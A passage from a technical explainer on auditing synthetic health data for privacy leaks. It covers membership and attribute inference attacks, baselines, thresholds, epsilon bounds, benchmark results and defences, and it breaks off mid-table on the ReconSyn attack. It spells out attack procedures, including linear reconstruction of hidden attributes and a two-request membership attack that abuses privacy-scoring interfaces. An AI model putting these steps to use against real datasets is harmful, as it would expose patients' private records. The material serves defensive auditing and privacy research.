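| A | woman | under 60 | no |
| B | woman | 60 or over | yes |
| C | man | under 60 | yes |
| D | man | 60 or over | no |

The attacker finds the share of records with lung disease in each group of the synthetic file. Every group contains two real patients, so the attacker doubles that share to estimate how many of them have the disease.

| Group | Share in synthetic file | Equation |
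|---|---|---|
| Women | 55% | *a* + *b* = 1.1 |
| Men | 85% | *c* + *d* = 1.7 |
| Under 60 | 50% | *a* + *c* = 1.0 |
| 60 or over | 90% | *b* + *d* = 1.8 |
| Non-smokers | 55% | *a* + *d* = 1.1 |
| Smokers | 85% | *b* + *c* = 1.7 |

Adding the three equations that contain *a* gives 3*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 3.2. The first two rows give *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 2.8. Subtracting leaves 2*a* = 0.4, so *a* = 0.2. The other equations then give *b* = 0.9, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9. The attacker rounds these values and concludes that everyone except A has lung disease.

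B, C and D account for nearly all the disease cases among synthetic women, under-60s and non-smokers, the groups A belongs to, leaving little to attribute to A. At least half of each group has the disease, so an attacker who looked only at those rates would have guessed that A has it. This is why the attacker needs the other patients' attributes. In a real attack, the thousands of estimates are slightly inconsistent, so no set of values fits them all and the program finds the set with the smallest total error.

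#### Results

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on Californian responses to the American Community Survey, with sex as the hidden attribute, and on calls to San Francisco's fire department, where the hidden attribute was whether the call involved an advanced life support unit. They used 1,000 real records from each dataset and ran 500 rounds. In each round, they picked a random record with a unique combination of known attributes, set its hidden attribute by coin toss, and fitted the generator to the altered data. No general pattern can predict a coin toss, so an attacker without the synthetic data would be right half the time.

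The attack did best against RAP, a generator that adjusts synthetic records until their counts match those in the real data.

| Synthetic records released | Correct, survey | Correct, fire calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

With a million records, this attack beat the nearest-record and predictor attacks by 9.6 points on the survey and 4.8 points on the fire calls. It also worked against BayNet, the Bayesian network. It did no better than guessing against CTGAN, but CTGAN's output was too inaccurate for much research. No generator without differential privacy kept attackers below 60% accuracy while reproducing the real counts to within about 20% on average. This makes sense because the attack relies on the accurate counts that make synthetic data useful.

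Unlike the membership attacks by Guépin and colleagues, this attack improved a lot with additional samples. Increasing the number of synthetic records from 1,000 to a million raised its accuracy by 15 to 22 points, because larger samples give more precise counts. A hospital that tests a small file and later lets users sample from the model could badly underestimate this risk.

#### How realistic the attacker is

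The attack needs no reference sample, but it does need the known attributes of everyone in the training data, which an insurer with one applicant does not have. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an attacker could get them when an organisation publishes the same records more than once. For example, the US Census Bureau has released its Survey of Income and Program Participation both as individual records and as a synthetic file that adds tax data.

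A hospital could create the same situation by publishing its patients' records without names or diagnoses and later adding a synthetic file with diagnoses. For a single release, though, a complete list of the patients and their attributes would usually be harder to get than a reference sample. If the attacker's list were incomplete, the counts would include patients missing from it, which would presumably make the attack less accurate. A large patient register should also be harder to attack than 1,000 records, because there are more values to solve for and each person affects the counts less.

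The coin toss gives a clean baseline but can create implausible records. If the hidden attribute is sex, the altered record might list someone as both a wife and male. A generator might ignore such a record, or memorise it because it is unusual, so the results may not hold exactly for real values.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock retested the attack using people's real values and found that simple predictors did at least as well. For income on 1,000 census records, linear reconstruction scored 63.3 on members, compared with 67.0 for a random forest. General patterns may explain part of this difference, since they help a predictor guess real values but not coin tosses. But linear reconstruction also had a slightly smaller gap between members and non-members, at 4.0 points compared with 5.5 for the random forest. They did not test RAP, the generator where the attack had its clearest advantage.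 Linear reconstruction is therefore most worth adding to an audit when the generator is designed to match counts closely and the attacker could plausibly have the other columns.

### Choosing the baseline

Researchers agree that attribute attacks need a baseline, but disagree about which one to use.

**With and without the target.** Stadler and colleagues apply the definition directly. They fit some generators to data that include the target and others to data in which a random record replaces the target. They then subtract the attacker's success rate in the second case from the rate in the first. This removes the guesses the attacker could get right even when the target was absent, so it already accounts for the objection by Annamalai and colleagues that such guesses were common.

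Stadler and colleagues mainly report "privacy gain", which is how much smaller the attacker's advantage is with synthetic data than with the raw data. They tested five unusual patients in Texas hospital records, and the gain was nearly perfect for length of stay but low for race. The low gain for race doesn't necessarily show a leak, because for the patient they examined more closely, even the raw data had given the attacker little advantage, so synthetic data could hardly reduce it. An auditor should therefore report the advantage as well as the gain.

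**A control group.** The with-and-without method requires many new generators for each target. Anonymeter, a tool that Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) present in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, needs only one. It runs the same attack on training records and on held-out control records, then calculates

*R* = (*r*_train − *r*_control) / (1 − *r*_control),

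where each *r* is a success rate. Dividing by 1 − *r*_control shows how much of the possible improvement the attacker achieved. In the lung disease example, *R* = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3.

Anonymeter also compares the attack with random guessing and flags the result for the auditor to discard if the attack does no better. This prevents auditors from mistaking the failure of a badly designed attack for evidence that the file is safe.

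The formula can exaggerate small differences when the control group's success rate is high. A rise from 99% to 99.9% gives *R* = 0.9, although the insurer has learned almost nothing new. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* therefore treats the relative risk as unacceptable only if the absolute risk also exceeds its own threshold.

The control group must also be independent of the training data. If one member of a couple is in the training data and the other is in the control group, the first person's record may help the attacker guess the second person's address or income. The baseline would then be too high, and the audit would understate the leak.

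Imputation fills in missing values by predicting them from the other columns. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks on trained classifiers with imputation by someone who had similar real records but no access to the classifier. For patients' ethnicity in Texas hospital data, imputation was right 72% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common value. The best attack that only queried the classifier was right 74% of the time, and three others were right 58% to 64% of the time. The attacks mostly revealed what anyone could have inferred from comparable data.

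Their argument applies even more clearly to synthetic tables, because an attacker who trains a predictor on the table is doing imputation with synthetic records. But the strength of the baseline depends on how much information the imputer has. The next table shows, for each method, how many of the 100 patients it ranked most likely to be Hispanic were actually Hispanic.

| Real records available | Imputation | Attack by querying the classifier |
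|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 |

When the attacker had few real records, it learned a good deal about the population from access to the classifier. Jayaraman and Evans consider this a privacy risk too, because knowing more about the population allows more accurate guesses about individuals, whether or not they were in the training data. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) similarly treats an attack that beats imputation from imperfectly matched data as evidence of leakage. Such a result shows that the attacker learned something from the classifier, but not that this depended on the target's record being in the training data.

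The distinction affects what to do about the result. If the hospital's file reveals that nearly everyone in one occupation has lung disease, removing the applicant's record won't protect her. The hospital would have to decide whether that pattern should be public.

*Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses a similar baseline for synthetic tables. It compares a nearest-neighbour predictor trained on synthetic records with one trained on separate real records. Only the auditor uses the real records, so an audit can need reference data even when the attack does not.

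**The best prediction from the original data.** Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, describe an attack that predicts construction workers' sex with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attack has revealed nothing about any individual. They also describe an earlier study of a model for dosing the drug warfarin. The attack seemed to beat the baseline by 22 points when the baseline ignored what the attacker already knew about each patient, but it did only 3 points better on patients in the training data than on patients outside it.

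A stricter baseline that has been proposed is the best prediction anyone could make from the original data after removing the target's record. It can give a different answer from a control group. Suppose an attack on a noisy synthetic file is correct for 75% of members and 65% of non-members, while a good predictor trained on the other patients' real records is correct 80% of the time. The measured leak is 10 points against the control group but zero against the stricter baseline. The control group is the better choice for finding out whether using someone's record exposed her, because the attacker doesn't have the other patients' real records.

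Francis and Wagner also let the attacker decline to guess when it is unsure, because an attack that is nearly always right about 2% of patients and poor on the rest can look harmless on average. In tests on moderately anonymised data, more than a quarter of the attacks were rated safe under the older method but risky under theirs. The stricter baseline can only make attacks look less successful, so the increase probably came from letting the attacker choose whom to guess about.

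A control group is the practical starting point for most audits because it needs only one generator and can cover thousands of patients. The auditor can then save the slower with-and-without comparison for a few patients with rare combinations of attributes, whose leakage the average might hide.

### Inferring facts about the whole dataset

Some attackers use property inference to learn about the dataset as a whole. A rival hospital might want to know what share of the patients are women, or how many have private insurance. Removing one patient hardly changes the answer, so the baseline should instead be the estimate the rival could have made from public information. The leakage is how much more accurate the rival's estimate becomes than that baseline.

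If the property is a column in a synthetic table, the attacker can calculate the share from the file. For images, the attacker has to work out the property from each picture. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of doing this. In the simpler attack, the attacker draws random images from the generator, uses a classifier to label each one as, say, male or female, and calculates the share.

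In the other version, the attacker can also choose the generator's inputs, which are otherwise random numbers. The attacker trains shadow GANs on datasets with known shares of men and women, then searches for the inputs whose output images best reveal those shares. This worked better than random sampling when the attacker could draw only about 100 images, but random sampling was more accurate with larger samples.

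| Property inferred | Average error, random samples | Average error, chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men in celebrity photographs | 2.4 points | 9.8 points |
| Share of young people in photographs of faces | 9.7 points | 10.1 points |
| Income groups in US census data | 2.9 points | 4.5 points |

Both attacks use auxiliary data drawn from the same population as the training data but sharing no records with it. The simpler attack uses this data only to train the classifier, while the second also uses it to train the shadow GANs. Zhou and colleagues report that the simpler attack works well even when the attacker knows nothing about the training data, which suggests that a classifier trained on other faces is good enough. For a property as common as gender, an attacker could use an existing classifier and collect no data. An unusual medical finding would be harder, because the attacker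 would first need labelled scans.

Property inference can also improve membership attacks. Zhou and colleagues raised the AUC on celebrity faces from 0.52 to 0.61 by adjusting each photograph's membership score using the person's attributes and the inferred make-up of the training data. This adjustment should help only when the mix of people in the training data differs from that of the non-members, so the gain would reflect a difference between groups rather than a trace of any person's record.

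## Setting up the test and reading the result

The hospital's auditor has every real record and can use them to measure how well the insurer's attack would work, as long as the attack uses only information the insurer has.

### Dividing the records

The auditor should set records aside before anyone trains or tunes the generator. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues used 80% of each table for training, 10% as held-out non-members and 10% as reference data for the attacks that need it. They chose this split because few data owners would withhold half or more of their records just to test privacy.

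The held-out and reference records must belong to different people. DOMIAS divides by the density of reference records around the target, so a held-out patient who was also in the reference data would raise that density and lower her score, making her look less like a member. With such overlap, the attack would seem to work even if the generator had memorised nobody.

The number of held-out records limits how low a false positive rate the auditor can measure. With 50 non-members, one false accusation gives a rate of 2%. Pathak and colleagues report results at a false positive rate of one in a million, but they had only about 85,000 non-members from the census table. One false accusation among those gives a rate about twelve times as high, so they had too few non-members to support those results.

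Next, the auditor prepares the columns as the attacker would, without using the training records to set scales or category codes. The auditor also has to decide which columns the attacker knows. The insurer doesn't know the applicant's tumour stage, for example, so its attack shouldn't use that column.

Giving the attacker every column can make the risk look smaller, so it is not necessarily the more cautious test. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, which reports an expert panel's recommendations, cites a simulation in which the measured membership risk fell on average as the attacker used more columns. This may be because each extra column adds differences unrelated to membership.

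### Choosing whom to test

The same panel advises against testing only records picked in advance as vulnerable, because the auditor may pick the wrong ones. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *The DCR Delusion*. They ran a shadow-model attack on all 1,000 people in the training data of a Bayesian network fitted to US census records. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. Attacking only the 100 people who looked most vulnerable, as they did in their other tests to save time, would have missed at least half of those 200.

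Isolated records are still worth testing because Meeus and colleagues found that they tend to be more exposed than others. The auditor can run attacks that need little compute, such as closest-record distance, on every patient. For shadow-model attacks, which need a lot of compute, a reasonable compromise is to test a random sample and a separate group of isolated patients, and to report the two results separately. Pooling them would make the average depend on how many isolated patients the auditor included.

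### Several attacks and several runs

An outsider has to choose an attack without knowing which will work best. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran eight attacks on 2,565 synthetic datasets. The most successful, the Data Plagiarism Index (DPI), had the highest AUC on only 16% of them. DPI finds the target's nearest neighbours in a pool of synthetic and reference records and divides the number of synthetic neighbours by the number of reference neighbours.

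Attack rankings also differ between benchmarks, even when largely the same team runs them. In the *Ensembling* study, plain closest-record distance ranked second among the individual attacks, although it uses no reference data. The version corrected with reference data ranked last in that study but third in *Synth-MIA*.

A sign error might explain this. The corrected score, as printed in both papers, subtracts both the distance to the nearest synthetic record and the distance to the nearest reference record. A correction for isolation should add the second distance, because an isolated person is far from everyone. If the code followed the printed formula in one study but not the other, the results could differ this much. An auditor should check the sign before using this attack.

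Combining attacks is less risky than relying on one. When Ward and colleagues combined the eight attacks by majority vote on each record, this strategy had an average AUC rank of 3.7 among 11 strategies, compared with 5.5 for DPI. It was rarely the best strategy on a given dataset but seldom among the worst.

If an auditor runs ten attacks and reports the best result, that result may be high by chance. It is safer to choose the attack and its settings on one part of the test data and report the result on another. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) did this in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* when they audited a generator with differential privacy. They used 400 outputs to train the attack, 200 to set its threshold and another 400 to measure its success.

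The auditor should also fit the generator several times on the same training data, changing only the random seed. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in the Averages* that the usual method, which draws a new training set each time, wrongly classifies a substantial number of records as low-risk. For example, if the hospital's data include only one man under 40 with breast cancer, he may be highly exposed. Other random samples of patients might include several such men, and averaging over those samples would hide his risk. If the hospital plans to publish one particular file, the auditor should report the result for that file as well as the average and spread across seeds.

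### The auditor's score and the attacker's decision

The auditor needs the true labels to calculate the AUC or the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. In the contest described in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, for example, the scoring program used the labels to find the threshold that flagged 10% of non-members. The insurer has to choose a threshold without labels and then decide how far to trust the result.

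How far it should trust an accusation depends on how many of its suspects are members. Suppose an attack catches 25% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members, as the winning attack without access to the generator's parameters did on single tables in that contest. If a share π of the suspects are members, the share of accusations that are right is

0.25π / [0.25π + 0.10(1 − π)].

| Among 10,000 suspects | Half are members | One in 100 is a member |
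|---|---|---|
| Members | 5,000 | 100 |
| Members caught | 1,250 | 25 |
| Non-members accused | 500 | 990 |
| Accusations that are right | 71% | 2.5% |

In both cases, an accusation multiplies the odds of membership by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. Even odds become 2.5 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become 2.5 to 99.

The 2.5% should only partly reassure the hospital. An insurer that screens thousands of applicants could profit from charging the accused more, even if most accusations are wrong. It may also start with a stronger suspicion about a particular applicant, for instance because she lives near the hospital and takes a drug that doctors mainly prescribe for cancer.

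### Setting a threshold blind

The simplest rule is to accuse a fixed share of the suspects, usually the half with the highest scores. When Ward and colleagues applied this rule to their attacks on data from the generator TabSyn, many pairs of attacks gave different results for 20 to 40% of the records. Two random selections of half the suspects would differ on about 50%, so whether an applicant is accused depends heavily on which attack the insurer chooses.

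An attacker who knows the size of the training set, *n*, can estimate how many people to accuse. Hayes and colleagues assumed that everyone in the training set was on the list of suspects, so their attacker accused the top *n*. *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and Fang, 2022) covers the more common case, where the suspects are a random sample of the population. If the training set contains *n* of the *N* people in that population, about *n*/*N* of the suspects should be members.

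Both rules need a list of candidates. With a single applicant, the insurer has to use a fixed cut-off, such as classifying the applicant as a member if their record is within some distance of a synthetic one. El Emam and colleagues classified a person as a member if any synthetic record differed from theirs in at most five columns. But one of their tables, of Covid-19 cases in Ontario, had only six columns. Anyone who shared a single value with any synthetic record would therefore have been classified as a member, which is practically everyone.

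The next table compares the rules on 10,000 suspects. It assumes that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the attack again catches 25% of members at a 10% false positive rate. The AUC is then about 0.67.

| Rule | Accused, if half are members | Right | Accused, if one in 100 is a member | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse the top half | 5,000 | 62% | 5,000 | 1.5% |
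| Accuse as many as there are members | 5,000 | 62% | 100 | 4% |
| Fixed cut-off that flags 10% of non-members | 1,750 | 71% | 1,015 | 2.5% |

Knowing the number of members helps most when members are rare, because it stops the attacker from accusing thousands of people. The fixed cut-off looks good in the table only because it happens to flag 10% of non-members. An attacker without labels wouldn't know whether its cut-off flagged 10% or 60% of them.

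Reference data would largely solve this problem. The attacker could use some reference records as known non-members, score them, and set the threshold so that only 1% exceed it. It would have to keep these records separate from those it uses to calculate the scores. An attacker with only the synthetic file can't do this, so the auditor should report what the blind rules achieve as well as the AUC.

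#### A problem with the F1 score

Medical studies often report the F1 score, a combined measure of members caught and accusations that are right. An attacker who accuses everyone gets an F1 score of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.67 if half of the suspects are members and 0.02 if one in 100 is. El Emam and colleagues therefore measure how far an attack improves on that baseline:

*M* = (*F* − *F*_naive) / (1 − *F*_naive).

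They treat values up to 0.2 as acceptable, although the experts in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* couldn't agree whether to recommend that limit.

This correction makes tables with different shares of members easier to compare, but it can hide a serious leak. The attack in the example has an F1 score of 0.37 when half of the suspects are members. That is below 0.67, so *M* is negative and the file passes, even though 71% of the accusations are right. The file would also pass if an attack identified 10% of the members without a mistake. The auditor should also report the true positive rate at low false positive rates.

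### Converting the rates to epsilon

Differential privacy limits how successful any membership attack can be. If δ is zero, an attack's true positive rate can be at most *e*^ε times its false positive rate. An attack that catches 25% of members at a 10% false positive rate therefore implies

ε ≥ ln(0.25/0.10) = ln(2.5) ≈ 0.92.

If the hospital had advertised ε = 0.5, this result would suggest a mistake in the software or in the privacy calculation. But it can't confirm an advertised ε of 1, because a stronger attack might reveal more leakage.

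The bound of 0.92 also ignores sampling error. Ganev and colleagues allow for it by replacing the measured true positive rate with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, and the false positive rate with the upper end of its own:

ε ≥ ln[(TPR_low − δ) / FPR_high].

They also calculate a matching bound from the attack's "non-member" guesses and use the larger of the two. In this example, the first bound is larger whenever either is above zero.

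| Members and non-members tested | TPR_low | FPR_high | Lower bound on ε, with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 16.9% | 17.6% | 0 |
| 1,000 of each | 22.3% | 12.0% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 of each | 24.2% | 10.6% | 0.82 |

With only 100 of each, the auditor can't rule out that the attack does no better than guessing.

These confidence intervals assume independent trials. Scores for 1,000 patients from one generator aren't fully independent because they all reflect the same random fit, so a bound from a single file is only a rough guide. Ganev and colleagues avoided this problem by refitting the generator many times with and without one target. This is much slower, and even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above about 4.7 with their number of runs.

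### What the Synth-MIA benchmark found

Ward and colleagues applied their library to nine generators and 48 tabular datasets, with five seeds for each combination. The next table averages the results of the best attack on each synthetic dataset. The last column shows the share of members that scored higher than every held-out record.

| Generator | Mean best AUC | Members above every non-member |
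|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer | 0.594 | 5.3% |
| TabSyn | 0.569 | 4.3% |
| ARF | 0.564 | 3.3% |
| TVAE | 0.551 | 3.0% |
| Tab-DDPM | 0.548 | 2.7% |
| AdsGAN | 0.546 | 2.9% |
| CTGAN | 0.544 | 2.8% |
| N-Flow | 0.538 | 2.6% |
| PATE-GAN (ε = 1) | 0.536 | 2.7% |

Gen-LRA had the highest AUC most often, but on only 25% of the datasets, and every other attack was best on at least some. The three attacks with the best average AUC ranks, DPI, Gen-LRA and the corrected closest-record distance, all use reference data. An insurer with only the synthetic file would therefore probably do worse than the table suggests.

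#### How much of this is luck?

Ward and colleagues conclude from the last column that 2 to 5% of the training records are perfectly detectable. But some members will score higher than every non-member by chance. Suppose an attack's scores are meaningless and there are *h* held-out records. Any one of the *h* + 1 people (a given member and the non-members) is equally likely to have the highest score, so the member comes out on top with probability

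1/(*h* + 1).

The smallest table in the benchmark has 500 rows, which leaves about 50 held-out records and a chance rate of 2%. The largest tables have 1,000 held-out records in the test, so their chance rate is 0.1%. The average chance rate across all the tables listed in the paper is about 0.6% for a single attack.

Taking the best of several attacks raises this figure. With ten independent attacks, the expected best result is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9 times as high, or nearly 2%. The benchmark's ten attacks overlap, which reduces the effect, but trying several settings for Gen-LRA and DPI increases it. Luck could therefore account for more than half of the 2.6 to 3.3% that seven of the generators scored, but it is a less convincing explanation for the scores of TabSyn and RealTabFormer.

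The AUCs have the same problem. By a similar calculation, the best of ten independent attacks that are no better than guessing would have a mean AUC of about 0.54 on these tables. The generators at the bottom of the table may therefore have leaked very little on average, though they could still have leaked on individual datasets.

An auditor can measure the effect of luck by shuffling the "member" and "non-member" labels, finding the best attack again, and repeating this about 1,000 times. The real result should stand out clearly from the shuffled ones. This method requires no new generators or scores, and it accounts for the overlap between attacks.

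#### The PATE-GAN result

PATE-GAN is meant to provide differential privacy. It divides the training data among several "teacher" models, adds noise to their votes on whether a record looks real, and trains the generator using only the noisy votes. Even at ε = 1, on the ten tables where PATE-GAN leaked most, the best attack identified an average of 19% of members without misidentifying any non-members. Ward and colleagues conclude that even conservative versions of differential privacy can leak.

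Chance probably doesn't explain the 19%. On a table with 50 held-out records, the best of ten useless attacks would reach about 5.6% on average. Picking the ten worst tables afterwards would raise this, but probably not to 19%.

However, the result doesn't prove that PATE-GAN broke its guarantee either. At ε = 1, members can be up to 2.7 times as likely as non-members to get a very high score. With 50 held-out records, a correctly built generator that leaked as much as ε = 1 allows could therefore give a best result of about 15%. Even with no false accusations among 50 people, the attack's true false positive rate could be nearly 6%.

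An audit by Ganev and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the software was at fault. It covered six versions of PATE-GAN, including the one in the Synthcity library that Ward and colleagues used. In Synthcity's version, every teacher was trained on all the data instead of its own share, and an indexing error made the reported ε much too low. All six versions leaked more than ε = 1 allows, and none of the bugs had been fixed by February 2025.

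The 19% is therefore better evidence about this software than about differential privacy at ε = 1. A hospital that relies on a stated ε should have the code checked as well as the output. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* also recommends testing the output of differentially private generators in the same way as that of any other generator, unless ε is close to zero.

### Why closeness scores can't certify a file

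Many data owners check how close the synthetic records are to the training records instead of running attacks. In a common version of this test, the auditor measures the distance from each synthetic record and each held-out record to its closest training record. The file passes if the synthetic records are no closer than the held-out ones, usually judged by the 5th percentile of each set of distances. Other owners report only the average distance.

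These summaries can easily miss a leak that affects a few people. Suppose a file of 10,000 synthetic patients includes exact copies of ten real ones. The copies make up 0.1% of the file, so they barely change the average distance or the 5th percentile, and the file can still pass.

Results from actual attacks also support this. Ward and colleagues calculated a related score, how often synthetic records are closer to training records than reference records are, and found a correlation of only 0.225 with the best attack's AUC. The true relationship is probably stronger, because AUCs for small tables are noisy.

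The dataset sizes may also have affected the score. A private file should score 0.5, yet every generator averaged between 0.74 and 0.77. The synthetic files had eight times as many records as the reference sets, so a training record's nearest neighbour would usually be synthetic even without a leak. Unless the auditor compares equal numbers of records, a high score may be only weak evidence of a leak.

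Yao and colleagues tested the pass-or-fail version by fitting three older types of generator to three tables and attacking 100 vulnerable people in each. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed a strict test that combined closest-record distance with two similar measures. The attacks still had AUCs above 0.8 for some people. In the combination with the most failures, 12% of the datasets failed, but the attacks did just as well on those that passed.

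They found the same problem with newer diffusion models. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the closest-record test, yet an attack with no access to the generator beyond its output usually identified more than 5% of members without wrongly flagging any non-members. With 200 held-out records per dataset, random guessing would identify about 0.5%. The attacker also had shadow models trained on similar real data, so an insurer with only the file would probably do worse.

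Their evidence that the *average* distance is uninformative is weaker. For one generator, they compared each person's AUC with the average distance in the datasets used to attack that person, and found no relationship. But those datasets came from nearly identical training data, so the average distance could hardly vary from one person to the next. For the diffusion models, they had only ten datasets of each type.

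A file can pass and still expose someone. In the US census data, for example, only one person had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When CTGAN's training data included this person's record, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained that country. None contained it when the record was left out, presumably because CTGAN takes its list of countries from the training data.

An attacker who knew that only one person in the population was from the Netherlands could search the file for that value. A distance test would miss the leak, because the synthetic records with that value differed from the real person's record in most other ways and weren't the closest ones to it.

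Closeness tests can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (Du and Li, 2024) points out that some real records naturally lie close together, so a generator can produce near matches without memorising any of them. The expert panel recommends against using similarity scores on their own as evidence of privacy.

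## Choosing what to release after the test

If the audit finds that the synthetic file exposes some patients, the hospital can publish fewer records, alter them, filter out the riskiest ones or refit the generator with differential privacy. It can also restrict access or withhold the algorithm, but secrecy stops protecting patients once it is broken. Each measure stops only some attacks, and a badly designed filter can create a new leak.

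### How many records to publish

More synthetic records give an attacker more to work with, but three experiments seem to disagree about how much this helps.

| Experiment | Output, relative to the training set | Effect of more output |
|---|---|---|
| LevAtt on RealTabFormer (Ward and colleagues) | 0.25 to 10 times | AUC rose throughout, by up to 20 points between 1 and 10 times |
| Best attack in the *Synth-MIA* benchmark (Ward and colleagues) | 1 to 3 times | Small: the amount of output explained about 6% of the variation in AUC |
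| Shadow models built from samples (Guépin and colleagues) | 5 to 100 times | No significant change in accuracy |

Guépin and colleagues' result doesn't show that publishing 100,000 rows is as safe as publishing 5,000, because their attacker always judged the target generator on a random 1,000 samples, however many it drew. The rest only added records for building shadow datasets, and 5,000 were evidently enough for that.

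The other two experiments varied the amount of output under attack. *Synth-MIA* tested output only up to three times the size of the training set, averaged its results over nine generators and didn't include LevAtt, which looks for copied digits. RealTabFormer is prone to copying digits, so the size of the effect probably depends on what the generator leaks.

Rare copies become much easier to find in a larger release. Suppose the hospital trained its generator on 10,000 patients, and the generator reproduces one patient's long laboratory values once in every 20,000 rows on average. The chance that a file of *m* rows contains at least one copy is

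1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^*m*.

This is 12% for 2,500 rows, 39% for 10,000 and over 99% for 100,000. A larger file also contains more accidental near matches to non-members, which cancels some of the attacker's gain. For LevAtt, this cancels little of the gain when the copied numbers are long.

Attacks that rely on counts improve too, but only up to a point. One patient changes the share of records with a given combination of values by about 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the training set. The random error in a share *p* estimated from *m* synthetic rows is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). The two are equal when

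*m* = *n*²*p*(1 − *p*).

For a combination that ten of the 10,000 patients share, that is about 100,000 rows. Extra samples add little well beyond this point, because the remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in fitting the model and from the other patients. This is consistent with how linear reconstruction improved between 1,000 and a million synthetic records.

Some leaks barely depend on volume. If the file contains a country of birth that only one patient has, a single row is enough.

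The hospital should therefore set the audit's sample size to the total number of rows it expects to release from the same generator. Two files of 10,000 rows give an attacker as much information as one file of 20,000. Publishing fewer rows than there were patients should help, and LevAtt weakened when the synthetic file was a quarter or half the size of the training set. Guépin and colleagues expected the same for their attack but did not test it. A smaller file would also make researchers' estimates less precise.

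### Altering the output

Ward and colleagues tested two ways to disrupt the copied digits that LevAtt looks for. Digit Modifier works on the finished file. It replaces each digit with a random different one, with a probability that rises from *p*_min for values near zero to *p*_max for the largest value in the column:

*p*(*x*) = *p*_min + (*p*_max − *p*_min) × |*x*| / (largest absolute value in the column).

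Adding noise to the digits weakened the attack but made the synthetic data much less realistic. On artificial data whose values all lay close to 300, LevAtt had an AUC above 0.83 before any noise was added. As the noise increased, the gap between the real and synthetic distributions grew sharply. Changing the last digit of 302 might give 308, but changing the first might give 902, which is far outside the real range.

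The second method, the Tendency-based Logit Processor, acts while the language model is generating text. Before choosing each piece of text, the model gives every option a score, called a logit. The processor rescales these logits to run from 0 to 1, raises each to the power 1/*t*, and returns them to their original scale. The top option remains the most likely, but the alternatives become more likely than before. Suppose the logits run from 0 to 10, and two digits have logits of 10 and 5. The first digit would normally be about 148 times as likely as the second. With *t* = 2, the second logit rises to about 7.1, and the first digit is only about 19 times as likely.

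Ward and colleagues increased *t* until LevAtt's AUC fell below 0.55 or the attack identified fewer than 12.5% of members at a 10% false positive rate. Without the defence, the AUC was as high as 0.79. Predictive models trained on the altered data remained reasonably accurate, and one measure of statistical distance, maximum mean discrepancy, hardly changed.

That measure may make the method look better than it is. In the same paper's tests on prompted models, LLaMA and TabPFN-v2 both had an average discrepancy of 0.04, but their average Wasserstein distances were 1,369 and 1.01 respectively. The discrepancy can evidently stay low even when some values are wildly wrong. Ward and colleagues judged Digit Modifier mainly by Wasserstein distance, so the contrast between the two defences is less certain than it looks.

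LevAtt's failure is also unsurprising, because the defence was adjusted until the attack failed. The defence wasn't tested against attackers who know about it, and neither method offers a formal guarantee. A hospital that tries either method should also rerun all its other attacks. It could also round laboratory values to a clinically useful precision before training, so that the model has fewer digits to copy.

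### Filters and scores that reveal real records

Some providers remove synthetic records that are too close to real ones, but the gaps this leaves can show where the real records are. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) demonstrated this with two-dimensional data in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*. They drew 100,000 synthetic datasets directly from the underlying distribution, without training any generator on the private records, and then applied such a filter. Holes appeared in the data around the isolated real records, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese".

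Searching for holes becomes impractical in tables with many columns, unless the attacker already has a target, as the insurer does. Suppose the insurer estimates, from the synthetic records of slightly older and younger men, that a file of 100,000 should contain about five records very close to its applicant's. The chance of finding none by accident is *e*^−5, or 0.7%. In a file of 10,000 it would expect only half a record, so finding none would be very weak evidence. A filter is therefore most dangerous when combined with a large release or a sampling interface.

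#### Scores on demand

Commercial platforms often let users check a synthetic dataset against privacy scores such as the share of rows that exactly match a training record. Of 12 providers that Ganev and De Cristofaro tracked, five didn't offer differential privacy and relied on closeness scores or filters instead. Ganev worked for a provider, Hazy, at the time.

If users can submit their own data for scoring, they can easily infer membership. The insurer submits a synthetic file and notes the number of exact matches, then adds the applicant's record and submits the file again. If the number rises, her record, or one identical to it, was in the training data. This attack took two requests and less than a second, and it was right every time in tests. To find a missing attribute, the insurer tries each possible value in turn.

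ReconSyn, their more ambitious attack, recovers whole records without starting from a target:

1. Draw samples from the generator and look for small, isolated clusters.
2. Submit each candidate record for scoring, padded with about 100 copies of a common record whose distance to the training data is already known. The padding keeps the file's overall scores acceptable and lets the attacker work out the candidate's own distance.
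3. Keep any candidate whose distance is zero, since it exactly matches a training record.
4. Take the near misses and change one column at a time, keeping the changes that bring the record closer.

The table shows how many of the isolated training records the attack recovered across five types of generator.

| Data | Recovered by sampling | Recovered after altering near misses |
|---|---|---|
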